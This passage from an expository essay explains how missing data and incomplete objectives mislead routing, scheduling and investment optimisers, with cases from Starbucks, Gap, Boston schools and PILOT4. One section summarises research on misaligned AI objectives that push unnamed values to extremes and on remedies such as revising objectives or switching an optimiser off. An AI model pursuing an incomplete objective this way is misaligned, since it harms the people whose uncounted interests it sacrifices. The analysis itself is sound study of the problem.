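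The estimates can be quite inaccurate here and still lead to the best tour. For the missing distance from A to C, any value above 6 works. A straight-line estimate would fail only if the road were more than three times as long as the straight line, perhaps because of a river. For the missing distance from A to B, any value below 24 works, and a straight line can't be longer than the road.

### What zeros do in larger networks

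Two hundred places form 19,900 pairs, ignoring direction. If 1 percent of the distances are blank and the software reads them as zero, the solver has 199 zero-length links, an average of about two per place. A round that visits every place once has 200 legs, so if the blanks are scattered at random, the solver can build a large part of the round from links whose real lengths are missing from the data.

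In practice, missing distances more often fill a whole row and column, so one stop appears to be at zero distance from every other. Suppose we add a stop P with no known distances to the four-location example. The solver can place P between any two stops and replace the leg between them with two of zero length, so it looks for a short tour with a long leg to remove. It returns D-A-B-C-P-D, with a reported distance of 31, because going through P removes the leg of 14 from C back to D. If P is really beside A, the van drives about 59, whereas visiting P on the way past A would have kept the total near 45.

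A user in Colombia met a related failure, in which the map service itself returned false zeros. *wrong results in osrm self hosted api* (2022) describes how the user set up OSRM with a map of Colombia, together with the route optimiser VROOM, and requested the route between two points in Bogotá. The reply had the code "Ok", a distance of 0 and a duration of 0. It also listed both points as snapped to the same spot on a street called Rua Perimetral Norte Um, about 10,083 km away. When the user optimised deliveries in Barranquilla, one route covered a far larger area than the deliveries did.

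Nobody answered the question, but OSRM's documentation points to the cause. OSRM takes longitude first, and the user had sent latitude first, which moved both points to Antarctica. Both had the same nearest road on the map of Colombia, so the distance between them was zero. By default, OSRM does not limit how far a point can be from the road it is matched to. With a limit of, say, one kilometre, the request would have produced an error.

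A program can't reject every zero, because some are deliberate. Nextmv's documentation has an example with three stops in Kyoto and two vehicles whose starting places don't matter. The example's matrix needs rows and columns for the start and end of each vehicle, and these are filled with zeros, so 36 of the 42 entries off the diagonal are zero. The options printed with the sample result show Nextmv's matrix validation switched off.

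### What huge numbers do in larger networks

The jsprit user with 236 stops had only 1,888 of the 55,460 entries (3.4 percent) in the distance matrix. After the user filled the rest with 9,999,999,999, the program ran but returned visibly poor routes. It had produced good routes with the complete matrix from Google Maps. The forum adviser suspected that jsprit could no longer find sensible groups of neighbouring stops, and suggested haversine estimates for the missing pairs.

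Avoiding one blank leg cuts the total by nearly ten billion, more than any possible saving on real roads, so the optimiser minimises the number of blank legs before anything else. If a plan still needs one, its total is mostly filler. The filler value can also be too large for the software to handle. PyVRP's *FAQ* warns that the default value sometimes causes integer overflow, in which a sum exceeds the largest whole number the program can store, and that the solver can then get stuck. It recommends using a smaller value.

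If the business has more than one van, entering a huge number for a missing distance can make the solver use an extra van. In the four-location example, suppose the distances from B to A and from B to C are both missing and each counts as a million. A single van has to use at least one of them, because it must travel between B and either A or C. Two vans can avoid both if one drives D-A-C-D, which is 42, and the other drives from D to B and back, which is 40. If a second van costs nothing extra, the solver recommends this plan and reports a total of 82. The total is correct and the plan looks ordinary, but one van could have done the whole round in 45.

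Some routing software can leave customers out. Google's guide to OR-Tools explains how to allow this when demand exceeds the vans' capacity. The modeller sets a penalty for each dropped visit, and the solver minimises the total distance plus the penalties. In the guide's example, which has four vans and a penalty of 1,000 per dropped visit, the solver drops locations 6 and 15. To make as many deliveries as possible, the guide recommends penalties larger than the sum of all the distances.

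That advice assumes real distances. If every distance to and from B is missing and each counts as a million, visiting B appears to add about two million to the tour, so a solver with a penalty of 1,000 for dropping a stop will leave B out. It reports a total of 1,042, which is 42 for the remaining tour plus the penalty. Including B would actually have added 3. The list of dropped stops would include B, but it wouldn't show whether B was dropped because the van was full or because the address lookup had failed.

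### The costs of estimating and refusing

Straight-line estimates can lead to longer routes even when no distances are missing. OptaPlanner's *Vehicle routing with real road distances* describes a test with 50 places in Belgium and ten vehicles. The solver had five minutes to plan with straight-line distances and five minutes with road distances. On the real roads, the second plan was 108.45 km shorter, or almost 5 percent. This is one data set, and Belgium's road network is among the densest in the world. According to the article, the gain might be larger where roads are sparser.

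Mixing straight-line estimates with real road distances biases the solver towards roads with missing data. The straight line between the two Berlin streets is about a fifth shorter than the drive, so the solver would favour that road if its distance were the only estimate. This is a weak form of the false zero. Multiplying the estimates by a typical ratio of road to straight-line distance would reduce the bias, except where a river or a mountain makes the detour unusually long.

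An estimate is easier to correct if the software records where it used one. When OSRM finds no route, it leaves the cell blank by default. If the user sets a speed, OSRM instead estimates the missing driving times from straight-line distances and returns a list of the cells it filled. A reviewer can then check whether the van's route relies on any of those estimates.

Refusal prevents all of these errors, but it can delay deliveries. In *PointNotFound for valid location*, a business reported that GraphHopper's optimiser couldn't find one delivery address, although the point looked valid and close to a road. This was holding up a route planned for the next day. GraphHopper's support suggested switching the map data from TomTom to OpenStreetMap, which solved the problem. An operator without that help might have entered a zero to get the program to run. Refusal is also less useful if the error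 doesn't identify the missing entry. When the matrix failed for the user with random points in France, they saw no way to find the faulty pair except to send 2,500 separate requests.

GraphHopper later announced a compromise for its route optimiser in *New feature*. By default the optimiser still won't run if a vehicle can't reach a location by road. If the user changes one setting, it leaves out up to two such locations, plans the rest and lists the omitted ones as unassigned, with the reason. With three or more, it returns an error that names them all. The limit seems sensible, since one unreachable address is probably a problem with that address, while a long list of them suggests a problem with the whole file, such as swapped latitudes and longitudes.

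## Scheduling with missing times and missing costs

If a routing program has a false distance in its data, the van usually still reaches every customer but takes a longer route. A scheduling program also decides how much work fits into a day, so a missing time can make the schedule impossible to carry out. A missing cost is harder to notice because people can still carry out the schedule, and the model doesn't include the resulting loss.

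### Missing times

Suppose a technician works from 8:00 to 16:00, every visit takes one hour, and the drive from one customer to the next takes 30 minutes. If the model has no travel times, the optimiser fills the shift with eight visits. But a day with n visits actually takes n + 0.5(n − 1) hours, not counting the drives to and from the technician's home. Five visits take 7 hours and six take 8.5, so only five fit.

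The technician falls another half hour behind with each visit. The second customer expects someone at 9:00 and waits until 9:30, and the fifth waits from 12:00 until 14:00. Either the last three customers wait for another day, or the technician works three and a half hours of overtime. A manager who uses the same model to decide how many people to hire will plan for five technicians to cover 40 visits a day, when the company needs eight.

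Complaints would start on the first morning, but a rough repair can hide the fault. A dispatcher might leave travel out and enter every visit as 90 minutes. The plan then has five visits, which the technician can manage. But where customers live ten minutes apart, the technician could fit in exactly seven, with seven hours of work and six short drives. Nobody misses an appointment, so the company may never notice that it loses two visits a day.

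Missing set-up times, the time machines need for cleaning or changing tools between jobs, cause a similar problem. Suppose a paint shop has four white jobs and four black ones, each an hour long, and every change of colour takes 30 minutes of cleaning. Doing all the white jobs first takes 8.5 hours, while alternating the colours takes 11.5 because there are seven changes. If the software reads a blank set-up time as zero, both sequences appear to take 8 hours, so grouping the colours appears to save no time. If the deadlines alternate between white and black, the solver will alternate the jobs too. An experienced operator might regroup the jobs without reporting it, in which case the shop finishes nearly on time and the blank stays in the data.

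A blank capacity read as zero can keep a useful machine out of the plan, just as a false zero for vitamins can keep a good food out of a diet. Suppose a bakery has two ovens that each take 20 trays an hour, but the capacity of the second is left blank. If the software treats the blank as no limit, the plan may put all 80 of the day's trays into the second oven at once, which is impossible. If it treats the blank as zero, the plan uses only the first oven and takes four hours, when using both would take two. The bakers can follow this second plan, but they have to start earlier than necessary.

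| Fault | Resulting plan | When someone is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| No travel time | Eight visits where five fit | The first morning |
| Visits padded to 90 minutes | Five visits where seven would fit | Possibly never |
| Set-up time read as zero | Colours may alternate | The first day, unless the operator regroups the jobs |
| Oven capacity read as unlimited | Up to 80 trays in one oven | The first day with more trays than the oven holds |
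| Oven capacity read as zero | One oven does all the work | When someone asks why the other is cold |

Sometimes the people who carry out a schedule know it is harmful but have no way to enter the harm in the model.

### Closing-then-opening shifts

Kantor (2014), in the New York Times report *Working Anything but 9 to 5*, described the working hours of Jannette Navarro, a 22-year-old Starbucks barista and single mother in San Diego. She rarely learned her schedule more than three days before the week began, and then had to find someone to look after her son. According to passages quoted in Mother Jones' *How Software Turns Low-Wage Work Into Constant Chaos* (2014), Starbucks used Kronos software to work out from sales patterns and other data which of its 130,000 baristas each shop needed, and when. One Friday Navarro had to work until 11 p.m. and report again only hours later. Retail workers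 call a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next morning "clopening".

A scheduling program can assign one person to close and then open the next morning even when its objective doesn't reward this. Suppose the program minimises the wage bill while keeping enough staff in every hour. Quartz describes the commercial software in roughly these terms, with more workers at busy times and fewer on slow days. If two baristas earn the same, the wage bill is the same whether one closes and the other opens or one does both, so the solver may return either plan. Requiring each shift to start at least, say, 11 hours after the same person's last one ended would rule out the second plan, often at no extra cost.

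It isn't clear that Starbucks's software lacked information about its workers. Nation's Restaurant News quotes a company spokesman who said that the software drafted the schedule from the availability and preferences of everyone in the shop, and that managers could change the draft. But workers may overstate their availability. Kantor reports that Navarro feared she would get fewer hours if she asked for more stable ones. Someone with that fear has a reason to say she can work at almost any time, and the software would then treat a shift that disrupts her life as one she had offered to work.

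Within a day or so, Starbucks promised to post working hours a week ahead, make the software more flexible and end clopening (Hill, 2014, *Starbucks brews changes to its scheduling algorithm*). A survey by the Center for Popular Democracy, an advocacy group, later found that the company had fallen short. According to HR Dive, Starbucks disputed this and said all its baristas should be getting their schedules at least ten days in advance.

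### The stable-scheduling experiment at Gap

Retailers generally assumed that they could not match staff to customers without irregular schedules. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, tested this with the clothing chain Gap. They randomly assigned 19 stores around San Francisco and Chicago to a treatment group and 9 to a control group, and ran the experiment from November 2015 to August 2016. Both groups already published schedules two weeks ahead and had stopped using on-call shifts, which a store could cancel a few hours before they began. The experiment therefore measured the effect of further stability.

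Managers in the treatment stores tried to keep shift times the same from day to day and give employees the same shifts each week. They offered a core group at least 20 hours a week, and employees could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. Some stores also received extra staff when the researchers' analysis suggested that more staff would raise sales.

The 2018 report found that median sales rose 7 percent and sales per hour of labour rose 5 percent. The later journal article, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, reported a 3.3 percent increase in sales, with 1.8 percent less labour and 5.1 percent higher productivity. These are intent-to-treat estimates, which count every store in the treatment group whether or not its manager followed the programme. Since each practice was voluntary, they probably understate the effect of full adoption. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how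 better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* reports a 16.4 percent productivity increase from models that account for how far stores followed the programme, but that estimate needs additional assumptions, so 5.1 percent is the safer figure.

The gains came from costs that the scheduling software did not count. According to Williams and colleagues, a retailer's finance department typically starts with a store's sales or traffic in the same week of the previous year and adjusts for trends and the weather. A formula converts the expected sales into hours of labour. The software gives full-time workers their hours first and spreads the rest over many part-timers, according to when they are available. No step in this process assigns a higher cost to an irregular shift than to a regular one.

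Irregular schedules did cost the stores more. Managers told the researchers that people with changing start times arrived late more often, while those with regular shifts could catch the same bus every day. Experienced staff left, and their replacements got 8 to 12 hours of training. The stores offered so few hours that 49 percent of part-timers who answered a survey had a second job, which made them unavailable when a manager needed them. Managers also spent much of their time repairing the computer's schedules. In one large store, this took three days before the change to regular shifts and four hours afterward.

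Store managers could see these costs but headquarters could not, and some people there dismissed the managers' complaints as "emotional scheduling", a phrase that software vendors had promoted. The forecasting method could make the fault worse. If a store loses sales because it has too few experienced people on the floor, next year's forecast starts from the lower sales figure and allows fewer hours, and the smaller staff then looks sufficient in the software's data.

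The irregular hours had causes besides the software. Changes in customer traffic explained only 30 percent of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on late decisions at headquarters about promotions, deliveries and executives' visits. One manager planned for a delivery of 250 boxes and received 11, an error that adding a penalty for instability to the objective would not have corrected.

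The experiment also tested a bundle of practices in a small number of stores, so it can't show which practice mattered most. The researchers asked managers to rely less on the computer's schedule, rather than adding the omitted costs to the software and solving the problem again. The results are good evidence that these costs were large compared with the margins retailers compete over, but weaker evidence that a retailer could put reliable figures on them. According to HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds*, Gap had not committed to stable scheduling when the first results came out.

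Missing costs also differ in whether the retailer or its workers bear them. A retailer that overlooks lost sales has a wrong model of its own profits, and correcting the model serves the objective it already has. Equitable Growth's *Retail workers’ unpredictable schedules affect sleep quality* reports that poor schedules at Gap were associated with poor sleep, which is a cost to the workers. The company may bear some of that cost through tired staff, but the rest would not appear in its profit calculation even if every entry were correct.

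### Boston's school start times

In Boston, the disputed cost fell on families. The city's public schools start at different times so that one bus can serve up to three schools in a morning. A 1990 policy set the times at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 and required schools to rotate through them every five years, but the rotation never happened. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that elementary pupils started later in wealthier neighbourhoods, and that poorer high school students tended to start earlier than others. Early starts are especially hard on teenagers, whose body clocks shift during puberty. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that they start no earlier than 8:30.

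The three researchers, then all at MIT, first wrote a program to plan the bus routes. With the existing start times, its routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the routes that staff had drawn by hand. The district cautiously removed 50 buses in the first year and saved almost $5 million. The researchers then let the start times vary too. For every pair of schools and every pair of start times, they calculated a cost, which was lower the more easily one bus could serve both schools. The optimiser minimised the sum of these costs, and the district could add terms for other aims, such as later starts for teenagers. It repeatedly chose a few schools at random and found the best times for them, keeping the others fixed, until the total stopped falling. One solution needed only 450 buses.

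In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a reform that gave priority to students' health. The district used the model to compare scenarios and proposed start times for all 125 schools. K-12 Dive reports that roughly three-quarters of high school students would have started at what Delarue called "a more developmentally appropriate time". But parent groups asked for a review, and the district never put the new times into effect.

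One reading is that the model left out costs to families or gave them too little weight. When buses are limited, starting high schools later pushes other schools towards the early slot. If a seven-year-old's school day then ends two hours earlier, a parent may have to pay for afternoon care or change jobs. The district's budget includes the savings on buses but not the cost of that childcare. An optimiser with no term for this cost treats the earlier start as free, and it can make the same change at many schools.

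But the district did survey parents about their wishes, and Bertsimas and colleagues turned the answers into a preference score. Most parents favoured a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within a single school. The researchers calculated that even a slight improvement in the score would require many more buses. They describe the choice of start times as a policy problem with many stakeholders, and the algorithm as a way for districts to explore the trade-offs. On this second reading, the model's figures were reasonable and the dispute was over who should bear the burden. Martin similarly said of the bus routes that "there will always be tradeoffs" in Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019).

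One could test the two readings by entering the burden that a change of hours would place on each family and solving the problem again. If the new times were very different, the data were at fault, but if they were much the same, the parents and the committee disagreed about priorities. The survey couldn't settle this because it recorded which hours parents liked, not how much they needed them, so a parent who mildly preferred 8:00 looked the same as one whose job depended on it. Fewer parents also responded at schools with many disadvantaged pupils, so a score that pooled the answers would give those families less weight. "Underweighted" therefore seems a better description than "missing", though the designers may still be right about the politics. Delarue later worked on new start times for San Francisco's 133 public schools. UVA Darden, the business school where he now teaches, presents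 that work as a success.

### Why optimisation uses up what the objective leaves out

In both cases, several things that people value compete for the same hours or buses, and the objective includes only some of them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the general danger in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), part of an online discussion. When the objective depends on only some of the variables, he wrote, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them. The salt in Dantzig's diet was a variable of this kind.

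Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which this must happen. Their model has four parts:

- The state of the world is a list of L attributes, s₁ to s_L, all of which a person values. Each attribute sᵢ has a floor bᵢ below which it can't fall.
- The attributes share limited resources. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and increases with every attribute.
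- The person's true utility U(s) is also continuous and increases with every attribute.
- The optimiser's objective increases with each attribute it includes, but it includes only J of them, where J is less than L.

Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every unnamed attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a named attribute, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. Even then, the person may still be better off than before if the floor is comfortable.

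The second theorem concerns the cases in which the person ends up badly off. Its condition is that for every level of utility u, however low, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that no attribute can rise or fall forever while the state stays both possible and at least as good as u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete objective of the kind described and every unnamed attribute, full optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or below when the floor of that attribute is low enough.

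The proof in the forward direction extends the previous argument. Among the states with utility of at least u, one scores best on the incomplete objective. If the floor is low enough, the optimiser can still move a little from that state's unnamed attribute to a named one. The new state scores higher than every state with utility of at least u, so an optimiser that keeps approaching the maximum score must leave that set.

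Compactness is awkward to check, so the paper also gives a simpler set of conditions that guarantee it. Define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. It is enough that:

- each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and eventually approaches zero;
- U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute;
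- a further unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

In everyday terms, the more people have of something, the less another unit is worth compared with what it costs.

### A roster that leaves out rest

An invented coffee shop meets these conditions. One barista closes the shop in the evening and opens it 12 hours later. The owner could open for a total of x extra hours at the two ends of the night, which leaves the barista r hours of rest, so x + r ≤ 12. The first two extra hours bring in $50, and each further two hours bring in half as much as the two before. The harm from lost rest is $5 with 12 hours of rest and doubles with every two hours lost. The owner cares about both takings and rest, so the owner's utility is the extra takings minus the harm, U = 100(1 − 2^(−x/2)) − 320 × 2^(−r/2).

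| Extra opening hours | Hours of rest | Extra takings | Harm from lost rest | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 75 | 20 | 55 |
| 6 | 6 | 88 | 40 | 48 |
| 8 | 4 | 94 | 80 | 14 |
| 10 | 2 | 97 | 160 | −63 |
| 12 | 0 | 98 | 320 | −222 |

The best roster has about 4.3 extra hours. If the objective includes only takings, the optimiser continues to the last row, because every extra hour adds a little money. The final two hours bring in less than $2 and do $160 of harm. Early results would not reveal the problem, because takings and true value rise together at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in their example of a recommendation system whose objective includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. Utility rises, levels off and then falls.

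A sufficiently high floor prevents this outcome. If a law requires eight hours between shifts, the optimiser gives the barista exactly eight, as the first theorem predicts. The true value is then 55, almost the best possible. The optimised roster becomes worse than the original only if the floor is below about 3.4 hours. The damage in this example is also limited, because rest can't fall below zero. Utility can become arbitrarily low only if an unnamed attribute can keep getting worse.

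The result also depends on opening and rest drawing on a shared resource. If the owner had a second barista to open the shop, longer hours need not reduce anyone's rest. Leaving rest out of the objective would do no harm if an hour of opening were always worth more than an hour of rest, however little rest remained, because giving up rest would then be the right choice by the owner's own values.

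Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to hold the unnamed attributes at their starting values, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain, provided that the objective values the named attributes correctly at those fixed levels. But in the coffee shop, holding rest at 12 hours rules out any extra opening, so the owner avoids the harm but gives up an improvement of 60. It is also hard to tell an optimiser to preserve attributes that nobody has listed.

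The second remedy is to revise the objective as conditions change. At the start, a little more opening time is worth 20 times as much as the same amount of rest, so pursuing takings alone is an improvement at first. The owner would check the roster after each small change and stop at about 4.3 extra hours, when a little more of either is worth the same. The proof requires the optimiser to change the world slowly compared with how often the owner checks, and not to waste resources. A wasteful optimiser could destroy a great deal of rest for a tiny increase in takings between two checks, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Another approach, inverse reward design, treats the written objective as evidence of what its author wanted, not as a complete statement of it.

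The theorems cover objectives that always reward more of each named attribute. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell on the Alignment Forum, accepts that his remark is probably true when a system pushes some variable to an unusual value, but doubts that it is obvious when the variables need only be plausible. An owner who asked for about four extra hours instead of as much money as possible would leave the barista with eight hours of rest. Even so, the post's title classes attempts to make an outcome less variable as dangerous optimisation. For instance, a shop that must never be short of staff might keep people on call all night.

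Applying the theorems to Gap or Boston also requires deciding whose utility U represents. The proofs assume one person who values every attribute but has named only some of them. This fits Gap's lost sales well, because the company cared about sales but its software did not count the sales lost to irregular shifts. It fits the workers' sleep only if the company cares about their sleep or if U represents the utility of society as a whole. In Boston, parents disagreed about the best hours even within one school, so someone would have to decide how to combine their preferences into a single U before comparing it with the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave that problem to future work.

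## Whether better optimisers are misled more by errors in the data

The coffee shop's roster gets worse as the optimiser searches harder, because the objective leaves out rest. Errors in the entries might have the same effect, because they make some plans look better than they are and a stronger optimiser is more likely to find those plans. The saying "garbage in, garbage out" implies instead that bad data lead to a bad plan whatever optimiser one uses. Research on business decisions, investment, linear programming and delivery routes supports each idea in some cases and contradicts it in others.

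### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions.

In the simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero. The errors in the estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, so each estimate is as likely to be above zero as below it. The highest estimate is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. The option with the highest estimate therefore looks better than it is seven times out of eight, and its estimate averages 0.85.

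The general proof is short. Let μ be an option's true value and V its estimate. Call the option with the highest estimate w, for winner, and the one with the highest true value b, for best. Then

V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(w) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The left-hand inequality holds because no option is truly worth more than b, and the right-hand one holds because no estimate is higher than the winner's. The final expression is the error in the estimate of b. Since the estimates don't affect which option is b, this error averages zero. The disappointment, V(w) − μ(w), therefore can't be negative on average.

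When the true values are equal, the disappointment grows with the number of options. It is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten, according to Smith and Winkler's figures, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). For 30 options it is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

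A route optimiser chooses among far more than 30 plans, but many of them share most of their legs and therefore most of their errors. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of shared errors with two equally good options, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average. If the errors are always the same, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time and the bias disappears.

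Options of equal value are the worst case. If the options differ, the best one wins more often, and its own estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler calculated the effect for three options whose true values are evenly spaced, but a mistake in their simulation made the disappointment look much too small. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the article, gave new figures:

| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard deviations of the error | Chance of choosing the best option | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment |
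|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

With a gap of one, the decision-maker finds the best option nearly three times out of four and still overestimates the winner by half a standard deviation. A decision-maker can therefore overestimate an option and still choose well. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), arguing that the curse is in the over-optimistic estimate, not the decision. In the example with three worthless options, no choice was better than another.

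Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker knew beforehand. Suppose that the true values of options of this kind follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and that the error in estimate Vᵢ has standard deviation σᵢ. The expected true value, given the estimate, is then

αᵢVᵢ + (1 − αᵢ)m, where αᵢ = τ² ÷ (τ² + σᵢ²)

This formula shrinks every estimate towards m, and it shrinks noisy estimates the most. The result is the average true value of options with that estimate, so it is still right on average for whichever option is chosen. Ben-Haim objects that the decision-maker must first specify the two bell curves. If the guess at m or τ is poor, some of the disappointment can return.

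If the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them lowers the scores but leaves their order unchanged. If some are noisier than others, the order can change. Suppose m is 0 and τ is 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 with an error of 2, so α is 0.2 and the shrunken value is 0.6. Option B has an estimate of 1.5 with an error of 0.5, so α is 0.8 and the shrunken value is 1.2. An optimiser that uses the raw estimates picks A, although B has the higher expected value. The curse leads to a worse choice here because it favours the options with the noisiest estimates.

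The same formula shows the effect of a wider search when the noise is equal. If τ and σ are both 1, the best-looking of 10 options has an average estimate of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. With 100 options, these averages rise to 3.55 and 1.77. The wider search therefore finds a better option on average, but overestimates its value by more.

### The dispute over error maximisation

Investors have debated this problem for decades. Mean-variance optimisation, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, divides money between assets to get the highest expected return for a given risk. The entries in its model are the expected return and variability of each asset and the correlation between each pair. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the method tends to maximise the effects of errors in these entries, and that without constraints it can do worse than putting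 the same amount into every asset. He also conceded that the method was better than many ad hoc techniques.

*Error Maximization*, a chapter in a guide to asset allocation, describes how an optimiser puts too much money into assets whose returns the analyst has overestimated, or whose variability or correlations the analyst has underestimated.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Two shares have the same expected return, a standard deviation of 20 percent a year and a correlation of 0.95. The objective is expected return minus 2.5 times the variance, so the best plan puts half the money in each. If the analyst overestimates one return by one percentage point, the optimiser puts all the money into that share. If the error is two points, it puts in 150 percent and pays for the extra by selling borrowed units of the other share. If the shares were uncorrelated, the one-point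 error would move the split only to 52.5 and 47.5 percent.

The loss is smaller than the change in the plan suggests. By the investor's own objective, the one-point error costs a quarter of a percentage point a year with the correlated shares and about a hundredth of a point with the uncorrelated ones. The error changes the mixture of correlated shares so much because they are close substitutes, which is also why the wrong mixture isn't much worse than the right one. But the loss grows with the square of the error, so a two-point error costs one point a year with the correlated shares.

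In 2006 Mark Kritzman dismissed the charge of error maximisation as hype. He used two examples, one with eight country indices that had nearly identical returns and one with four indices that had very different ones. Michaud (2019), in his *Comment on* Kritzman's article, answered with a simulation. He treated Kritzman's figures as the truth and simulated 60 months of returns from them. The optimiser then chose a portfolio using only the simulated returns, and Michaud scored that portfolio against the truth. For the eight countries, the average scores were:

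| Aversion to risk | Optimised with true figures | Equal shares | Optimised with 60 months of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

Equal shares beat the optimiser at every level of risk aversion. With the four dissimilar indices, the two did about equally well.

Michaud has a commercial interest in the result because he runs New Frontier Advisors, which sells a competing method called Michaud optimization. His comment cites that method as an example of the refinements that optimisers need. (The firm has also published *When Michaud Optimization Fails*, which reports that the method lost to Markowitz's in about 30 percent of simulated cases.) The simulation seems fair, but the eight-country case suits equal shares unusually well. At the lowest level of risk aversion, equal shares score 4.5 out of a possible 4.6, so an optimiser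 could beat them by only about 0.1 but could fall far below them if it is imperfect.

Later work suggests that the quality of the forecasts decides the matter. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the poor record of optimised portfolios on the practice of estimating future returns from short recent samples. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation What If We Can Forecast?*, derive a formula for the investor's expected utility in which the number of assets, N, appears in the term

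(N − 1)(IC² − 1/T)

IC is the correlation between forecast and actual returns, and T is the number of months of data. Other things equal, more assets help the optimiser if IC² is larger than 1/T and hurt it if IC² is smaller. With ten years of data, the break-even correlation is 0.09. Allen and colleagues cite earlier estimates of IC between 0 and 0.1, so many investors would fall below break-even. Their formula also explains why previous researchers disagreed, since some had assumed forecasting skill without estimation error and others the reverse.

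### Tiny errors in PILOT4

In some linear programs, much smaller errors can ruin a plan. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski examined 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection for testing solvers. Their most striking case was PILOT4, which has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints.

In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski print one of these constraints in full. It requires a weighted sum of the variables to be at least 23.387405, and most of the weights are numbers such as −15.79081 and −84.644257. Such figures usually describe industrial processes or demand forecasts, so Ben-Tal and colleagues assume that only the first three or four digits are reliable. They treat one weight, exactly 1, as certain.

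In the solver's optimal plan, the term with the certain weight contributes 104,958 and the uncertain terms subtract 104,935, which leaves just the required 23. If every uncertain weight is really 0.1 percent larger in size, the uncertain terms subtract another 105. The sum then falls to about −82, a shortfall of 450 percent of the required amount.

It would be bad luck for every error to point the same way, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also changed each uncertain weight at random by up to 0.1 percent in either direction. The plan broke the constraint half the time, and in 18 percent of cases it fell short by more than 150 percent of the requirement. They give the average shortfall as 125 percent. Judging by the printed weights, this is the average over the cases in which the constraint fails, and the average over all cases would be about 60 percent. (An earlier survey, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski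 (2002), in *Robust optimization*, gives the size of the changes as 0.01 percent, but the 450 percent follows only from 0.1.)

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski used even smaller random changes, of 0.01 percent, for all 90 problems. In 13 problems, the optimal plan then violated at least one constraint by more than 50 percent of its right-hand side. The violation exceeded 100 percent in six of these and reached 210,000 percent in PILOT4.

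These percentages need careful interpretation. Nobody knew the true data, so the researchers guessed from the form of each entry whether it was uncertain. They treated simple fractions and all the weights in equations as exact. A shortfall of 105 is very large compared with a requirement of 23 but small compared with terms of 100,000, and which comparison matters depends on what the constraint represents. In 77 of the 90 problems, no constraint failed by more than half its right-hand side.

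The results do show a drawback of exact optimisation. A solver that goes to a corner of the feasible region leaves no slack in several constraints, so any error in the wrong direction violates them. The final gain in the score can also be tiny. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski used robust optimisation, which requires a plan to satisfy the constraints for every value within a stated range, and found plans that could withstand errors of 0.1 percent and whose objective was never more than 1 percent worse.

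Small errors can ruin the objective as well as the constraints. In an example from the 2002 survey, an optimiser sets the strengths of an antenna's 40 rings to make it sensitive in one range of directions and almost insensitive in another. The calculated sensitivity in the unwanted directions is only 0.018, compared with about 1 in the useful ones. When the researchers changed each setting by up to 0.1 percent, the unwanted sensitivity rose to between 97 and 536. The design evidently relies on huge signals from different rings cancelling almost exactly, as the large terms do in PILOT4.

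### Noisy distances in vehicle routing

In *Impact of Distance Data Inaccuracies on Vehicle Routing Algorithms*, Guillen Reyes, Potvin and colleagues (2023) tested whether data errors mislead stronger optimisers more. They examined two common suspicions. One is that a sophisticated method is not worth using when the errors in the data are larger than its advantage over simpler methods. The other is that the best optimisers tend to choose the roads whose lengths the data understate most.

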